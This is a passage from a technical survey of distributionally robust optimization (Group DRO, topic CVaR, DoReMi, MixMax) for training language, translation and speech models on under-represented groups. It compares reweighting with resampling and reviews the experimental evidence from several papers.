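The basic Group DRO update has no parameter like α. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, so all the weight can end up on a group that makes up a thousandth of the corpus. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) combines the same exponential update with a cap of 1/k on each weight, which minimizes the average loss of the k worst groups. With ten groups and k = 2, no group can have more than half of the weight. If the groups are equal in size, CVaR sets the same limit at α = 0.2. The method needs a sample from every group at every step, which is practical for ten topics but not for thousands of clusters.

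A softer option is to penalise weights that differ from uniform. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts λ times the KL divergence between the group weights and uniform weights from the adversary's objective. The adversary's best weights are then proportional to exp(loss / λ). With λ = 0.2, the losses of 0.3 and 0.1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. These weights change only when the losses change.

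### Reweighting the loss or resampling the data

Topic CVaR and Group DRO both multiply gradients by weights. An alternative is to sample sentences from the groups in the desired proportions and leave the gradients unchanged. Reweighting and resampling give the same average gradient but different individual steps. Suppose reviews make up 10% of the data and news the other 90%, but reviews should count for 50%. Reweighting multiplies the gradient of every review by 5 and that of every news sentence by 0.56. If all the original gradients are equally large, this raises their mean squared size to 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9 = 2.78 times its original value, while resampling leaves it unchanged.

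*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows how reweighting can fail in a model with a single parameter. The loss has two minima, and the better one suits a group that should count for 60% but makes up only 10% of the data. Reweighting therefore multiplies that group's gradients by 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, one example from the group moves the parameter past the better minimum to a point twice as far from it on the other side. The other 90% of examples have no effect near that minimum. The mean squared distance from it therefore grows by a factor of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 at each step, and the parameter moves to the worse minimum. With resampling, the factor is 0.55 and the parameter stays near the better minimum. A lower learning rate would also prevent the overshoot, but it would slow training.

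Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found the same difference in machine translation. They trained models to translate from English into Romanian, which had 600,000 sentence pairs, and into one other language with plenty of data. When the other language was Czech, the variance of the gradient's size was 2.25 with reweighting and 0.62 with resampling. Resampling converged faster, especially when they strongly favoured Romanian. With enough training, both techniques reached the same validation loss.

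Faster convergence brings a risk of overfitting, because drawing a small group more often means repeating its text. Li and colleagues set each language's share in proportion to its size raised to the power 1/τ. With 40 million sentence pairs for French, τ = 5 lifts Romanian from 1.5% of the training examples to about 30%, so each Romanian sentence comes up some 20 times as often. The model overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French. Their remedy was to train with τ = 5 at first and then return to proportional sampling. In a test with more languages, this gained 3.1 points over proportional sampling on the languages with little data and lost 0.2 on those with plenty. (The points are BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.)

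One reason to reweight rather than resample in worst-case training is that the adversary needs a loss estimate for every group, and resampling would soon draw a group with a very low weight too rarely to provide one. DoReMi therefore draws all groups equally often while it adjusts the weights, and multiplies each group's loss by its weight. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) does resample, but only once per pass over the data. It updates the weights using moving averages of the losses, then draws the sentences for the next pass in the new proportions.

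*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* compared the techniques in language-model pretraining. Sampling each batch in the desired proportions gave a lower validation loss, and reached it sooner, than sampling the groups equally and multiplying their losses by weights. Resampling is therefore the better default when the weights change slowly and no group's share gets close to zero.

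### Groups whose loss stays high

The exponential update works badly when a group's loss stays high whatever the model does, because that group's weight keeps growing until the other groups have almost none. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in speech recognition for several languages. The loss used to train the models tends to rise with the length of a recording. The Spanish recordings were often long, so Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the models recognised best. A log loss summed over whole sentences can have the same effect on text.

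They computed each language's loss on batches of about equal total duration and slowed the growth of large weights by changing the update to

new weight of g ∝ old weight of g × exp(η × loss on g / (old weight of g + s))

where s is a smoothing constant. If the losses stay the same, the weights now settle where weight plus s is proportional to the loss. With losses of 0.3 and 0.1 and s = 0.1, they settle at 0.8 and 0.2, whereas the original update would push them towards 1 and 0. The two changes together cut the error rate of the worst language by up to 47.1%. The smoothed update still cannot tell a neglected group from an inherently hard one, but it limits the damage from confusing them.

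A group's weight can also fall so close to zero that it takes many multiplicative updates to recover. Xie and colleagues guard against this in DoReMi by mixing the weights with 0.1% of a uniform distribution after every update. With 22 groups, this keeps every weight above about 0.000045. From there, at their step size of η = 1, a group whose loss is 0.2 nats above the others' needs about 50 steps to reach half of the total weight. They did not extensively tune the step size or the 0.1%.

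Computing losses from small batches causes further problems. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using only 448 training messages. The three smaller models did worse with group DRO than with ordinary fine-tuning, by an average of 1.91 points on the main labels, measured in F1, which combines precision and recall. They attribute this partly to batches that contain few examples of some groups and to weights that react to each batch separately. Their method smooths each group's loss over time, raises the weight only of groups that remain hard, and never lowers the others below their normal weight. All four models did better with it than with ordinary fine-tuning.

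### Models that memorise their training data

Stable weights don't help if the model can drive the loss on every training example to zero, because the adversary then can't raise the loss by reweighting the groups. Sagawa and colleagues studied this with classifiers that reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training data. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Task | Training setup | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
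| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water birds and land birds in photographs | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour in photographs | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping is a form of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. A strong penalty on large parameters worked about as well for the photographs but did not help with the sentences. The early-stopping results overstate Group DRO's advantage on the photographs, because early stopping hurt ordinary training there. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings for each method separately, Group DRO still led ordinary training by 91.4% to 63.7% on birds, 88.9% to 47.8% on hair colour and 77.7% to 66.4% on sentences.

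Models memorise small groups more easily than large ones, so training loss understates the loss on new examples more for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant to tune. A group of 100 examples gets ten times the correction of a group of 10,000. On the bird photographs, where the smallest group had 56 training examples, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

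A language model that reads each document once has little chance to memorise it. Memorisation becomes a problem again when a small group's documents have to be repeated to fill a large share of training, as the Romanian translations were. It shows up as a falling training loss on the up-weighted group together with a rising loss on new text from that group.

### Noisy losses and unstable weights

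Reading each document once creates another difficulty. Every batch contains new text, so a group's loss rises and falls with the documents in the batch. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, from July 2026, shows DoReMi's weights oscillating violently throughout such training. DoReMi returns the average of the weights over all steps, which hides the oscillation but doesn't remove it. If a weight alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, a weight never used in training. The average may also take a large part of the corpus to settle.

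In the paper's alternative, ByDoRe, a small network uses the current losses to predict the parameters of a probability distribution, and the weights are drawn from that distribution. With this method, the weights changed smoothly. Models with a billion parameters averaged 48.5% on 13 tasks with ByDoRe's proportions and 47.9% with DoReMi's, and ByDoRe used about 87 times less computation to find its proportions. But ByDoRe optimises the loss on a chosen validation set, so it avoids the instability partly by giving up the worst-case objective. It does not protect groups that the validation set leaves out.

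Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, kept a worst-case objective and examined why plain Group DRO fails when losses are noisy. They trained a small model to imitate three specialised teacher models, for mathematics, code and instruction following. The loss was the KL divergence between the small model's predictions and the teacher's, which they estimated from a limited number of answers per step. They describe three instabilities:

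- Noise can decide which group looks worst. The worst group changed 52 times in 145 steps. Leaving out steps with extreme losses, the gap between the worst group and the next was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise more than half of the time.
- A brief spike can have a lasting effect. The loss on code rose to about 30 times its usual level within a dozen steps, and the weight on code went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end. In the Group DRO update, the logarithm of the ratio between two weights is η times the sum of all past differences in loss, so a spike never drops out of the sum.
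- The method can protect the wrong group. With the raw KL divergence as the loss, code eventually got all the weight, while instruction following, which had fallen furthest from its own best level, got almost none.

Each instability has its own remedy in their method, RDS-MOPD. The method first sets the shares by how fast each group is improving and how far it still has to go, but keeps them close to uniform when the differences are within the noise. It limits each new loss to a fixed factor above or below the recent median, and recalculates the shares at every update instead of accumulating them. Finally, it gives extra weight to groups whose loss has risen above their own lowest level so far, using

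weight ∝ initial share × exp(η × log(current loss / lowest loss so far))

with an upper limit on the logarithm. When Chen and colleagues inserted a single loss 64 times too high into a recorded training run, the shares were still off by 0.027 after 40 steps without the limit on losses, and by only 0.002 with it.

The table gives the average scores of three training runs per method, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Fixed mixture | Plain Group DRO | RDS-MOPD |
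| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 23.9 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 24.7 | 26.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 21.4 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 21.3 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.4 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 21.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

Plain Group DRO was unstable but still beat the fixed mixture on all six benchmarks. RDS-MOPD beat plain Group DRO on five of them, but some of that gain may come from how it applies the weights, since it resamples the data while plain Group DRO reweights the losses. Chen and colleagues think the reweighting amplified the noise.

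They also removed one remedy at a time, with a single run for each. Scores fell by 2.3% on average without the protection against noise, by 1.3% without the limit on spikes, and by only 0.5% without the extra weight for groups that had got worse, which is the worst-case objective itself. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from handling noise well.

Their definition of the worst case would also do little for the restaurant reviews. If the model has done poorly on a group from the start but improves slowly and steadily, that group is always at its own best level so far and gets no extra weight. For under-represented text, the limits on noise and spikes are worth adopting alongside an excess loss.

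## Checking whether performance was recovered

Training can run smoothly and still leave the reviews no better off. One way to express the benefit of a new method is the part of the excess loss that it removes:

recovered share = (L of the ordinary model − L of the new model) / (L of the ordinary model − L of the reviews-only model)

All the losses are measured on the same held-out reviews. A share of 0 means the new model does no better than ordinary maximum likelihood, and a share of 1 means it matches the specialist.

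### What a fair test needs

The recovered share does not measure performance on news, and a model can improve on reviews by getting worse at everything else. A fair test therefore includes the loss on every group.

The check also needs a comparison with the specialist, the model trained on the group alone, because some groups do badly for reasons that no weighting can fix. In an example from outside language, Koh and colleagues trained models on records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon actually had one. The models did worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, so under-representation can't have been the cause. Training models on just the worst-served groups did not reduce the disparities. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data are noisier for these groups, possibly because of biased policing.

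A worst-case objective helps a rare group by giving it more weight, but developers can do that without an adversary by sampling groups uniformly, which needs the same group labels and no extra algorithm. Only a gain over this baseline shows that adapting the weights to the losses is worth the added complexity.

Compared models should be trained for the same number of steps and tuned with equal care. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) simulated tuning with only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of starting value as it did between random seeds. Repeating a comparison with several seeds therefore doesn't protect against a badly tuned baseline.

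Developers also have to choose α without looking at the test set, because worst-case objectives are meant for tests that they can't foresee.

### How much topic CVaR recovered

Oren and colleagues report that topic CVaR lowered perplexity on Yelp from 43 to 37.5 when reviews made up 10% of the corpus. A model trained only on Yelp reached 32, so topic CVaR closed half of the gap. In log loss, the gap was 0.30 nats per token, and topic CVaR closed 0.14 of it, or 46%.

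Better topics would not have recovered much more performance. A version that used the true labels (Yelp and news) and early stopping did only slightly better than the version with inferred topics.

The prior penalty may explain the size of the gain. At α = 0.2, reviews can get at most half of the weight. Raising their share from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the largest possible penalty from 2.30 to 0.69 nats per review. If reviews average 12 tokens, as assumed earlier, the loss would fall by 0.13 nats per token and the perplexity to 37.6, almost exactly the measured value. The match is partly luck, since the sentence length is only illustrative. On the same assumption, the remaining penalty is 0.06 nats per token, but the remaining excess loss is 0.16. Something else must account for the difference, perhaps that reweighting multiplies the reviews' gradients without showing the model the reviews any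 more often.

On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity by about 4 points. The formal guarantee does not cover this case, but the result suggests that protecting performance on restaurant reviews also helps with similar text.

The sentences that improved most were typical comments about restaurants, such as praise for large portions, the taste of the food or the staff. Maximum likelihood still did better on the news-like reviews mentioned earlier. Oren and colleagues also plotted the losses of individual sentences from both sources. Topic CVaR did better on sentences with high losses, while maximum likelihood did better on those with low losses, many of them common news sentences. So reviews gained partly at the expense of news, but it is hard to say how much without an average loss for news.

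The table compares the experiment with the requirements for a fair test.

| Requirement | The Yelp experiment |
| --- | --- |
| Loss on every group | Perplexity for reviews, but only a plot of sentence losses for news |
| Specialist for comparison | Yes, the Yelp-only model |
| Uniform sampling as a baseline | No |
| Equal training | Same architecture, settings and number of steps |
| α chosen without the test set | No |

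In the main result, Oren and colleagues set α to the known share of reviews, with a minimum of 0.2. They also tested what happens when the share is unknown. A wrong α raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, depending on the true share. When reviews made up 10% of the corpus, every α they tried still beat maximum likelihood.

The cautious choice of α = 0.2 worsened results by about 2 points, or 0.06 nats per token, when the corpus consisted only of Yelp. That decline is modest compared with the gain of 0.14 nats under a large shift. A more common case without a shift is a mixed corpus and a test with the same mixture. Nine tenths of that test would be news, so any decline would depend on the average for news, which is missing.

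The experiment also used only small models and one pair of corpora. Results from larger language models offer little reassurance so far. Xie and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model directly on a worst-case objective, and it performed poorly.

### Translation between unequal languages

Multilingual translation is closer to language modelling than most other tests are, because the model also learns by minimising log loss on text. The groups are languages with known labels, and their sizes differ greatly. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* compares several worst-case objectives with temperature sampling, which raises the share of small languages by a fixed rule. The largest experiment used about 5 million sentence pairs, of which 50% were German, 36% French, 10% Tamil and 4% Turkish. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher is better.

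| Method | Into English: average | Into English: Turkish | From English: average | From English: Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional sampling (τ = 1) | 23.99 | 19.85 | 19.87 | 13.29 |
| Temperature sampling (τ = 5) | 24.76 | 21.89 | 20.29 | 16.09 |
| Nearly uniform sampling (τ = 100) | 24.43 | 22.44 | 20.13 | 16.44 |
| Group DRO | 23.38 | 21.89 | 19.01 | 15.52 |
| CVaR over languages | 23.97 | 20.61 | 19.82 | 14.33 |
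| The paper's own method | 25.06 | 22.33 | 20.72 | 15.53 |

Group DRO beat proportional sampling on Turkish by about 2 points in each direction, but sampling at τ = 5 did at least as well on Turkish and better on average. A fair test therefore needs a balanced baseline as well as proportional sampling.

Plain Group DRO considers only the highest loss. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three languages and another has 1.0 on all three. Group DRO prefers the second model, although almost any user would choose the first. The paper's method instead limits how far the mixture can move from the training shares, measured by the χ² divergence. For a small limit ρ, the worst-case loss is then

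average of the group losses + √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the group losses

with both figures weighted by the training shares. If the three languages are equally common and ρ is 0.1, the first model scores 0.64 and the second 1.0, so the order is now sensible.

The worst-case method's average score was 0.3 to 0.4 points above that of the best temperature, but this gain depended on resampling the data once per pass. Reweighting the gradients instead, with the same objective, lowered the scores to 24.57 and 19.99, below temperature sampling at τ = 5. The worst-case method with resampling offered a better compromise between languages, although Turkish, the smallest group, still did best with nearly uniform sampling in both directions, by a small margin.

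Adapting the weights during training can account for differences between languages that a rule based on dataset size misses. *Tencent's Multilingual Machine Translation System for WMT22 Large-Scale African Languages* (2022) argues that even perfectly balanced data would leave languages unevenly trained, because some are harder to translate and some benefit more from similar languages. In a second experiment in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, on transcripts of TED talks, Korean had the most data of eight languages but kept a high loss, so it had extra weight throughout training. Hindi had little data, but its loss soon fell, and its weight fell with it.

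In the same experiments, the result was sensitive to the reference loss. For translation from English into another set of eight languages, proportional sampling scored 21.46. The worst-case method scored 22.21 when its reference model was trained with proportional sampling, but only 21.37 when the reference model was trained with nearly uniform sampling. The model trained with nearly uniform sampling had memorised the few thousand sentences of the smallest languages, so its losses on them were unrealistically low. This made those languages appear to be far behind, and the worst-case method gave them too much weight.

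Xin and colleagues are more sceptical of adaptive weighting in general. Using translation from English into pairs of languages, they tested five methods that change task weights or gradients during training, but not Group DRO. For French and Chinese, a fixed sampling ratio could match the trade-off that each method reached. In most runs, the weights hardly moved. For French and Romanian, a fixed split of about 70 to 30 gave the best results on both languages, while the adaptive methods settled near equal weights and generalised worse.

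They also point out that computing a separate gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. At that speed, they could instead train an ordinary model four times as deep, which improved performance on both languages. Group DRO avoids this slowdown because it needs only the losses, but the criticism of weak baselines still applies to it. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) likewise describes fixed weights as matching or beating special optimisers, and notes that large text models usually apply these weights through sampling.

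### Languages with equal amounts of speech

The strongest evidence that a worst-case objective can do more than balance the data comes from speech recognition. Bartelds and colleagues formed five sets of six languages and gave every language one hour of training speech, so the baseline already sampled languages uniformly. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each set, then repeated this for two of the sets with more data, in amounts that differed between languages, for 14 comparisons in total.

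Plain Group DRO raised the worst language's error rate in 7 of the 14 cases and the average error rate in all 14. The largest increase was for Cantonese, whose error rate went from 66.9% to 105.4%. (Rates can exceed 100% because wrongly inserted characters count as errors.) A modified version, which slows the growth of large weights and matches the length of the recordings, lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 cases and the average in 13.

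The gains varied a lot. For Japanese, with one of the pretrained models, the error rate was 114.8% with ordinary training, 92.9% with Group DRO and 71.5% with the modified method. In another set of languages, the worst language's error rate fell only from 33.2% to 32.2%, and the average got slightly worse. Some of the advantage may also come from model selection, because Bartelds and colleagues chose the worst-case models by their improvement on the worst language in the development data, but chose the ordinary model by its development loss.

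These results support a carefully modified worst-case objective, but not plain Group DRO. They also concern groups that are hard even with equal amounts of data, whereas the problem with the reviews is their small share of the data.

### Group balancing in text classification

Text classification allows more direct comparisons with simple balancing, although the models predict labels instead of text. Koh and colleagues tested Group DRO on all ten of their datasets. It clearly improved on ordinary training only on CivilComments, where models identify toxic online comments and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.0% to 70.0%. Accuracy fell from 53.8% to 53.3% for the user at the 10th percentile on Amazon reviews by new users, and from 67.9% to 65.9% on code completion in unfamiliar repositories.

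This pattern fits the theory, because CivilComments is the only one of the ten datasets with a pure subpopulation shift. The others also have test data from reviewers, repositories, hospitals or places that are missing from training, and the guarantee does not apply to those.

Even on CivilComments, much of Group DRO's gain came from balancing. Two other methods, designed for different problems, reached 65.6% and 66.3% worst-group accuracy. Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementation, which sampled the minority group more often. This suggests that roughly 10 of the 14 points Group DRO gained were available without a worst-case objective.

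Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested this rival explanation in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They balanced groups either by sampling small ones more often or by discarding examples until every group was the size of the smallest. They tried 50 settings for each method, ran each setting five times, and selected models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data.

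| Task | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Discarding data | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour in photographs | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Water birds and land birds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Toxic comments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

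Group DRO has the highest average, but only because of the sentence task. On the other three tasks, it averages 81.3%, the same as balanced sampling and slightly less than discarding data. Discarding data also made each training epoch about eight times faster than with Group DRO.

Better tuning of the baseline matters at least as much. When Sagawa and colleagues introduced Group DRO, it beat ordinary training by 28 points on birds and 41 on hair colour. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, it won by only 1.6 and 7 points, mostly because ordinary training did much better. The gap on the sentence task hardly changed, from 11 points in the first tests to 10 in the later ones.

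The sentence task is thus the main evidence for Group DRO here, and Idrissi and colleagues offer an explanation. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction, which misleads the model, but only a small part of the data contains them. Discarding data until the groups are equal leaves about 9,000 of 206,000 examples, which is a lot to lose to remove a mild false clue. Balanced sampling did best when they stopped training after a few passes, so it also missed part of the data. Group DRO could make a smaller correction.

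They also found that group labels are most valuable for choosing between finished models. When they selected models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. These drops are larger than Group DRO's average gain of 7 points over ordinary training. A developer with only a few group labels should probably use them in the validation set first.

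*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to equalise group sizes can lower a simple linear classifier's error on the worst group if the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

These findings don't necessarily carry over to language models. Balancing helps a classifier partly by breaking a false association between a clue and a label, but training a language model on news doesn't create false associations about reviews in the same way. Discarding news to balance the data also leaves less text to train on.

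Still, the Yelp experiment contains something close to this baseline. Discarding news until it matched the 500,000 reviews would give a review share of 0.5. Ordinary maximum likelihood got much worse only below a share of 0.4, so its perplexity at 0.5 was probably much closer to 32 than to topic CVaR's 37.5. Uniform sampling from the full corpus would also make half of every batch reviews, without discarding any news. It could well have beaten topic CVaR on reviews, though these results don't show how either baseline would have performed on news.

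### When the worst case changes nothing

Worst-case training can also leave the outcome unchanged for a mathematical reason. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studies classifiers and uncertainty sets in which every example can get its own weight. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, worst-case error and ordinary error rank models in the same order, until the worst-case error reaches 1.

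CVaR at α = 0.1 measures the average error on the worst tenth of examples. If a model gets 5% of all examples wrong, half of its worst tenth is wrong, so its worst-case error is 50%. A model that gets 4% wrong has a worst-case error of 40%. The model that makes fewer mistakes has the lower error on both measures, so the worst-case measure gives no reason to prefer a different model.

Hu and colleagues prove related results for the smooth losses that developers use in training. With these losses, the worst-case objective acts like a steeper loss. It is more sensitive to outliers, but its target is still the best classifier for the training distribution.

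The result about ranking does not apply to log loss, because log loss can take many values and two models with the same average can have very different worst cases. When training and testing use the same loss, as in language modelling, Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss may bring real robustness, but warn that outliers can then dominate, which is how topic CVaR failed when it was used without topics.

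Their own remedy lets only the shares of known categories change. They tested it with linear models, including one that sorted messages from 20 online newsgroups into 7 broader classes, with the original newsgroups as the known categories. Oren and colleagues later adapted the remedy to topics.

| Training | Average error | Worst-case error over newsgroups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 19.0% | 35.6% |
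| Worst case over single messages | 20.6% | 37.8% |
| Worst case over newsgroups | 23.3% | 31.1% |

The ordinary model had lower worst-case and average error than the one trained for the worst case over arbitrary subsets. Worst-case training over real groups lowered the worst-case error by 4.5 percentage points but raised the average error by 4.3. The paper therefore supports worst-case training over real groups, despite seeming to count against the method, but developers should expect a higher average error.

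### Reasoning and debiasing

Recent work has used the same objective for language models after pretraining, but its groups have less to do with under-represented text. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from which answers are correct. They grouped problems by how often the model had recently solved them and gave more weight to groups with a high loss.

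Across several benchmarks, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct rose from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The other two models gained 5 to 6 percentage points. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%, compared with 37.7% for a simpler version of group DRO. The main figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may overstate the results of all the methods.

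A separate method left the weights unchanged and gave hard problems more attempts, keeping the average number of attempts the same. Its gains were about as large, so weighting by loss is not the only way to use training effort better. More importantly for rare text, these groups change as the model learns, because a problem leaves the hard group once the model can solve it. A restaurant review stays in its group however well the model learns to predict it. The experiment shows that focusing on current weaknesses can speed up learning, but it doesn't test whether the model recovers its performance for a small group of users.

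In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) applied worst-case objectives to BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words. They fine-tuned the models on sentences that mention people's gender, race, religion and other characteristics, then measured how often the models preferred stereotypes. A score of 50% means no preference.

When gender, race and religion were the smaller groups, BERT's stereotype score was 63.9% after ordinary training. Group DRO lowered it to 61.4%, and Gandhi and colleagues' own method, which infers groups with the help of demographic labels, to 56.5%. With topic CVaR, the score was 64.1%. They attribute topic CVaR's weak results partly to its topics, which did not correspond to the demographic groups.

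Their version of topic CVaR also differs from the original. It keeps the sentences with the highest losses inside each topic, whereas Oren and colleagues give more weight to whole topics with high baselined losses. Selecting single sentences brings back much of the problem that topics were supposed to solve, so the comparison is weak evidence against the original method. The stereotype scores also can't replace the loss on each group, because a model could become less stereotyped about a religion without getting better at predicting what its members write.

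## When a worst-case objective amounts to choosing data proportions

In several of these comparisons, sampling the groups equally did about as well as Group DRO. Perhaps a worst-case objective mainly finds good data proportions. If so, a developer could set the proportions first and then train as usual. Mathematical results support much of this idea, but only under conditions that real language models at best approximately meet.

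### From the worst case to a mixture and back

Słowik and Bottou study the worst-case objective that takes the maximum over groups g of the loss L(g, θ) minus a calibration constant r(g), and relate it to ordinary training on a mixture of the groups with proportions w.

Their Theorem 1 starts from a local minimum θ* of the worst-case objective, which means that no small change to the parameters improves it. If the groups' losses are differentiable at θ*, there are proportions w for which

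sum over groups of w(g) × (gradient of L(g) at θ*) = 0

So θ* is a stationary point of ordinary training on that mixture. The groups' weighted gradients cancel, so gradient descent started there would not move.

The proof depends on whether some weighted average of the groups' gradients at θ* is zero. If one is, its weights are the proportions. If none is, a small step in the direction opposite the shortest average lowers every group's loss, including the highest, which contradicts the assumption that θ* is a local minimum.

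For example, a model with one parameter θ might have a loss of θ² on news and 4(θ − 1)² on reviews. The larger of the two losses is minimized at θ = 2/3, where they are equal. The gradients there are 4/3 for news and −8/3 for reviews, which cancel if news gets a weight of 2/3 and reviews 1/3. Ordinary training on a corpus with one third reviews therefore leads to the same θ. Equal losses don't require equal proportions here because the loss on reviews changes faster with θ, so reviews need less weight.

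Conversely, by Theorem 3, if θ* is a local minimum of ordinary training on any mixture of the groups, it is also a local minimum of the worst-case objective with r(g) = L(g, θ*). With these constants, L(g) − r(g) is zero for every group at θ*. A better solution nearby would have to make all these differences negative, which means lowering every group's loss. That would also lower the average loss on the mixture, contradicting the assumption that θ* is a local minimum there.

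In the example, training on 10% reviews gives θ = 0.31, with a loss of 0.09 on news and 1.92 on reviews. If we use these two losses as the constants, this model solves the worst-case problem. Ordinary maximum likelihood is therefore worst-case optimal if we accept a loss of 1.92 on reviews, so calling a model worst-case optimal means little without stating the constants.

Theorem 1 also covers topic CVaR. Topic CVaR's uncertainty set contains infinitely many mixtures, but they are all averages of a finite number of extreme ones, and the theorem applies to those. The resulting training mixture is also in the uncertainty set. For example, if reviews are 10% of the corpus and α is 0.5, the training mixture contains at most 20% reviews.

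### The gap for non-convex losses

Theorem 3 requires a local minimum of the mixture loss, but Theorem 1 guarantees only a stationary point, which could also be a maximum. This difference doesn't matter for convex losses, because all their stationary points are global minima, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

Słowik and Bottou illustrate the problem with the losses tanh(1 + θ) and tanh(1 − θ), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. (They add a tiny multiple of θ² so that each loss has a minimum.) The larger of the two losses is smallest at θ = 0, where both are 0.76. With equal weights, the gradients cancel there, but the average of the two losses is at a local maximum. At θ = 3, one loss is 1.00 and the other is −0.96, so the average falls to 0.02. Ordinary training on the equal mixture would therefore move away from θ = 0, lowering one group's loss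 and raising the other's. Other proportions don't help, because the gradients at θ = 0 cancel only when the weights are equal.

Słowik and Bottou doubt that this happens much in large networks. In earlier measurements, the loss was almost flat around the path that training takes, apart from a few directions in which it curved upward. Słowik and Bottou call it a safe bet that extra parameters often remove the problem, but they don't prove it.

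Słowik and Bottou also argue that the usual algorithms would miss such a solution anyway. In the tanh example, giving more weight to the neglected group eventually makes the model jump to the opposite extreme. They conclude that, in practice, running such an algorithm does not differ substantially from training on a well-chosen mixture.

They also explain why raising a group's weight normally helps it. Suppose a developer gives reviews slightly more weight and retrains, and the new model is better on the new mixture but no better on the old one. The two mixtures differ only in the extra weight on reviews, so the loss on reviews must have fallen. (Retraining might instead find a model that is better on both mixtures, which is also progress.)

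*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) describes learning a suitable data distribution as equivalent to solving the worst-case problem. For non-convex losses, Theorem 1 establishes only a weaker result.

### Finding the mixture with MixMax

*MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) avoids the non-convexity by treating a model as a function that outputs probabilities instead of as a list of parameters. Log loss is convex in the probabilities, so averaging two models' probabilities never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. For example, if two models give a text probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their losses are 1.61 and 0.22, which average 0.92. A model that averages the probabilities gives the text 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. Averaging the parameters of two networks can give a loss higher than the average of their losses.

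Suppose that the model can represent any bounded function, that there are finitely many groups, and that the loss is bounded. (For log loss, it is enough that no outcome has a probability below some fixed positive number.) Thudi and Maddison prove that the order of minimising and maximising then doesn't matter:

minimum over models of [maximum over w of the mixture loss] = maximum over w of [minimum over models of the mixture loss]

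Solving the right-hand side means finding the lowest loss that any model can achieve on each mixture, then choosing the mixture where that loss is highest. For log loss, a model that fits this hardest mixture perfectly also solves the worst-case problem.

The lowest achievable log loss on a mixture of texts is the mixture's entropy, which is a concave function of the proportions. A concave function has no local maxima below its global maximum, so finding the worst-case mixture is a simple optimization problem with one variable per group, however many parameters the final model has.

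The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a separate proxy model on each group.
2. Start with equal proportions.
3. On a sample of texts from each group, compute the probabilities that the current mixture gives them, which are weighted averages of the proxies' probabilities.
4. Compute the gradient of the mixture loss with respect to each proportion, and apply the Group DRO update to the proportions with these gradients in place of the losses.
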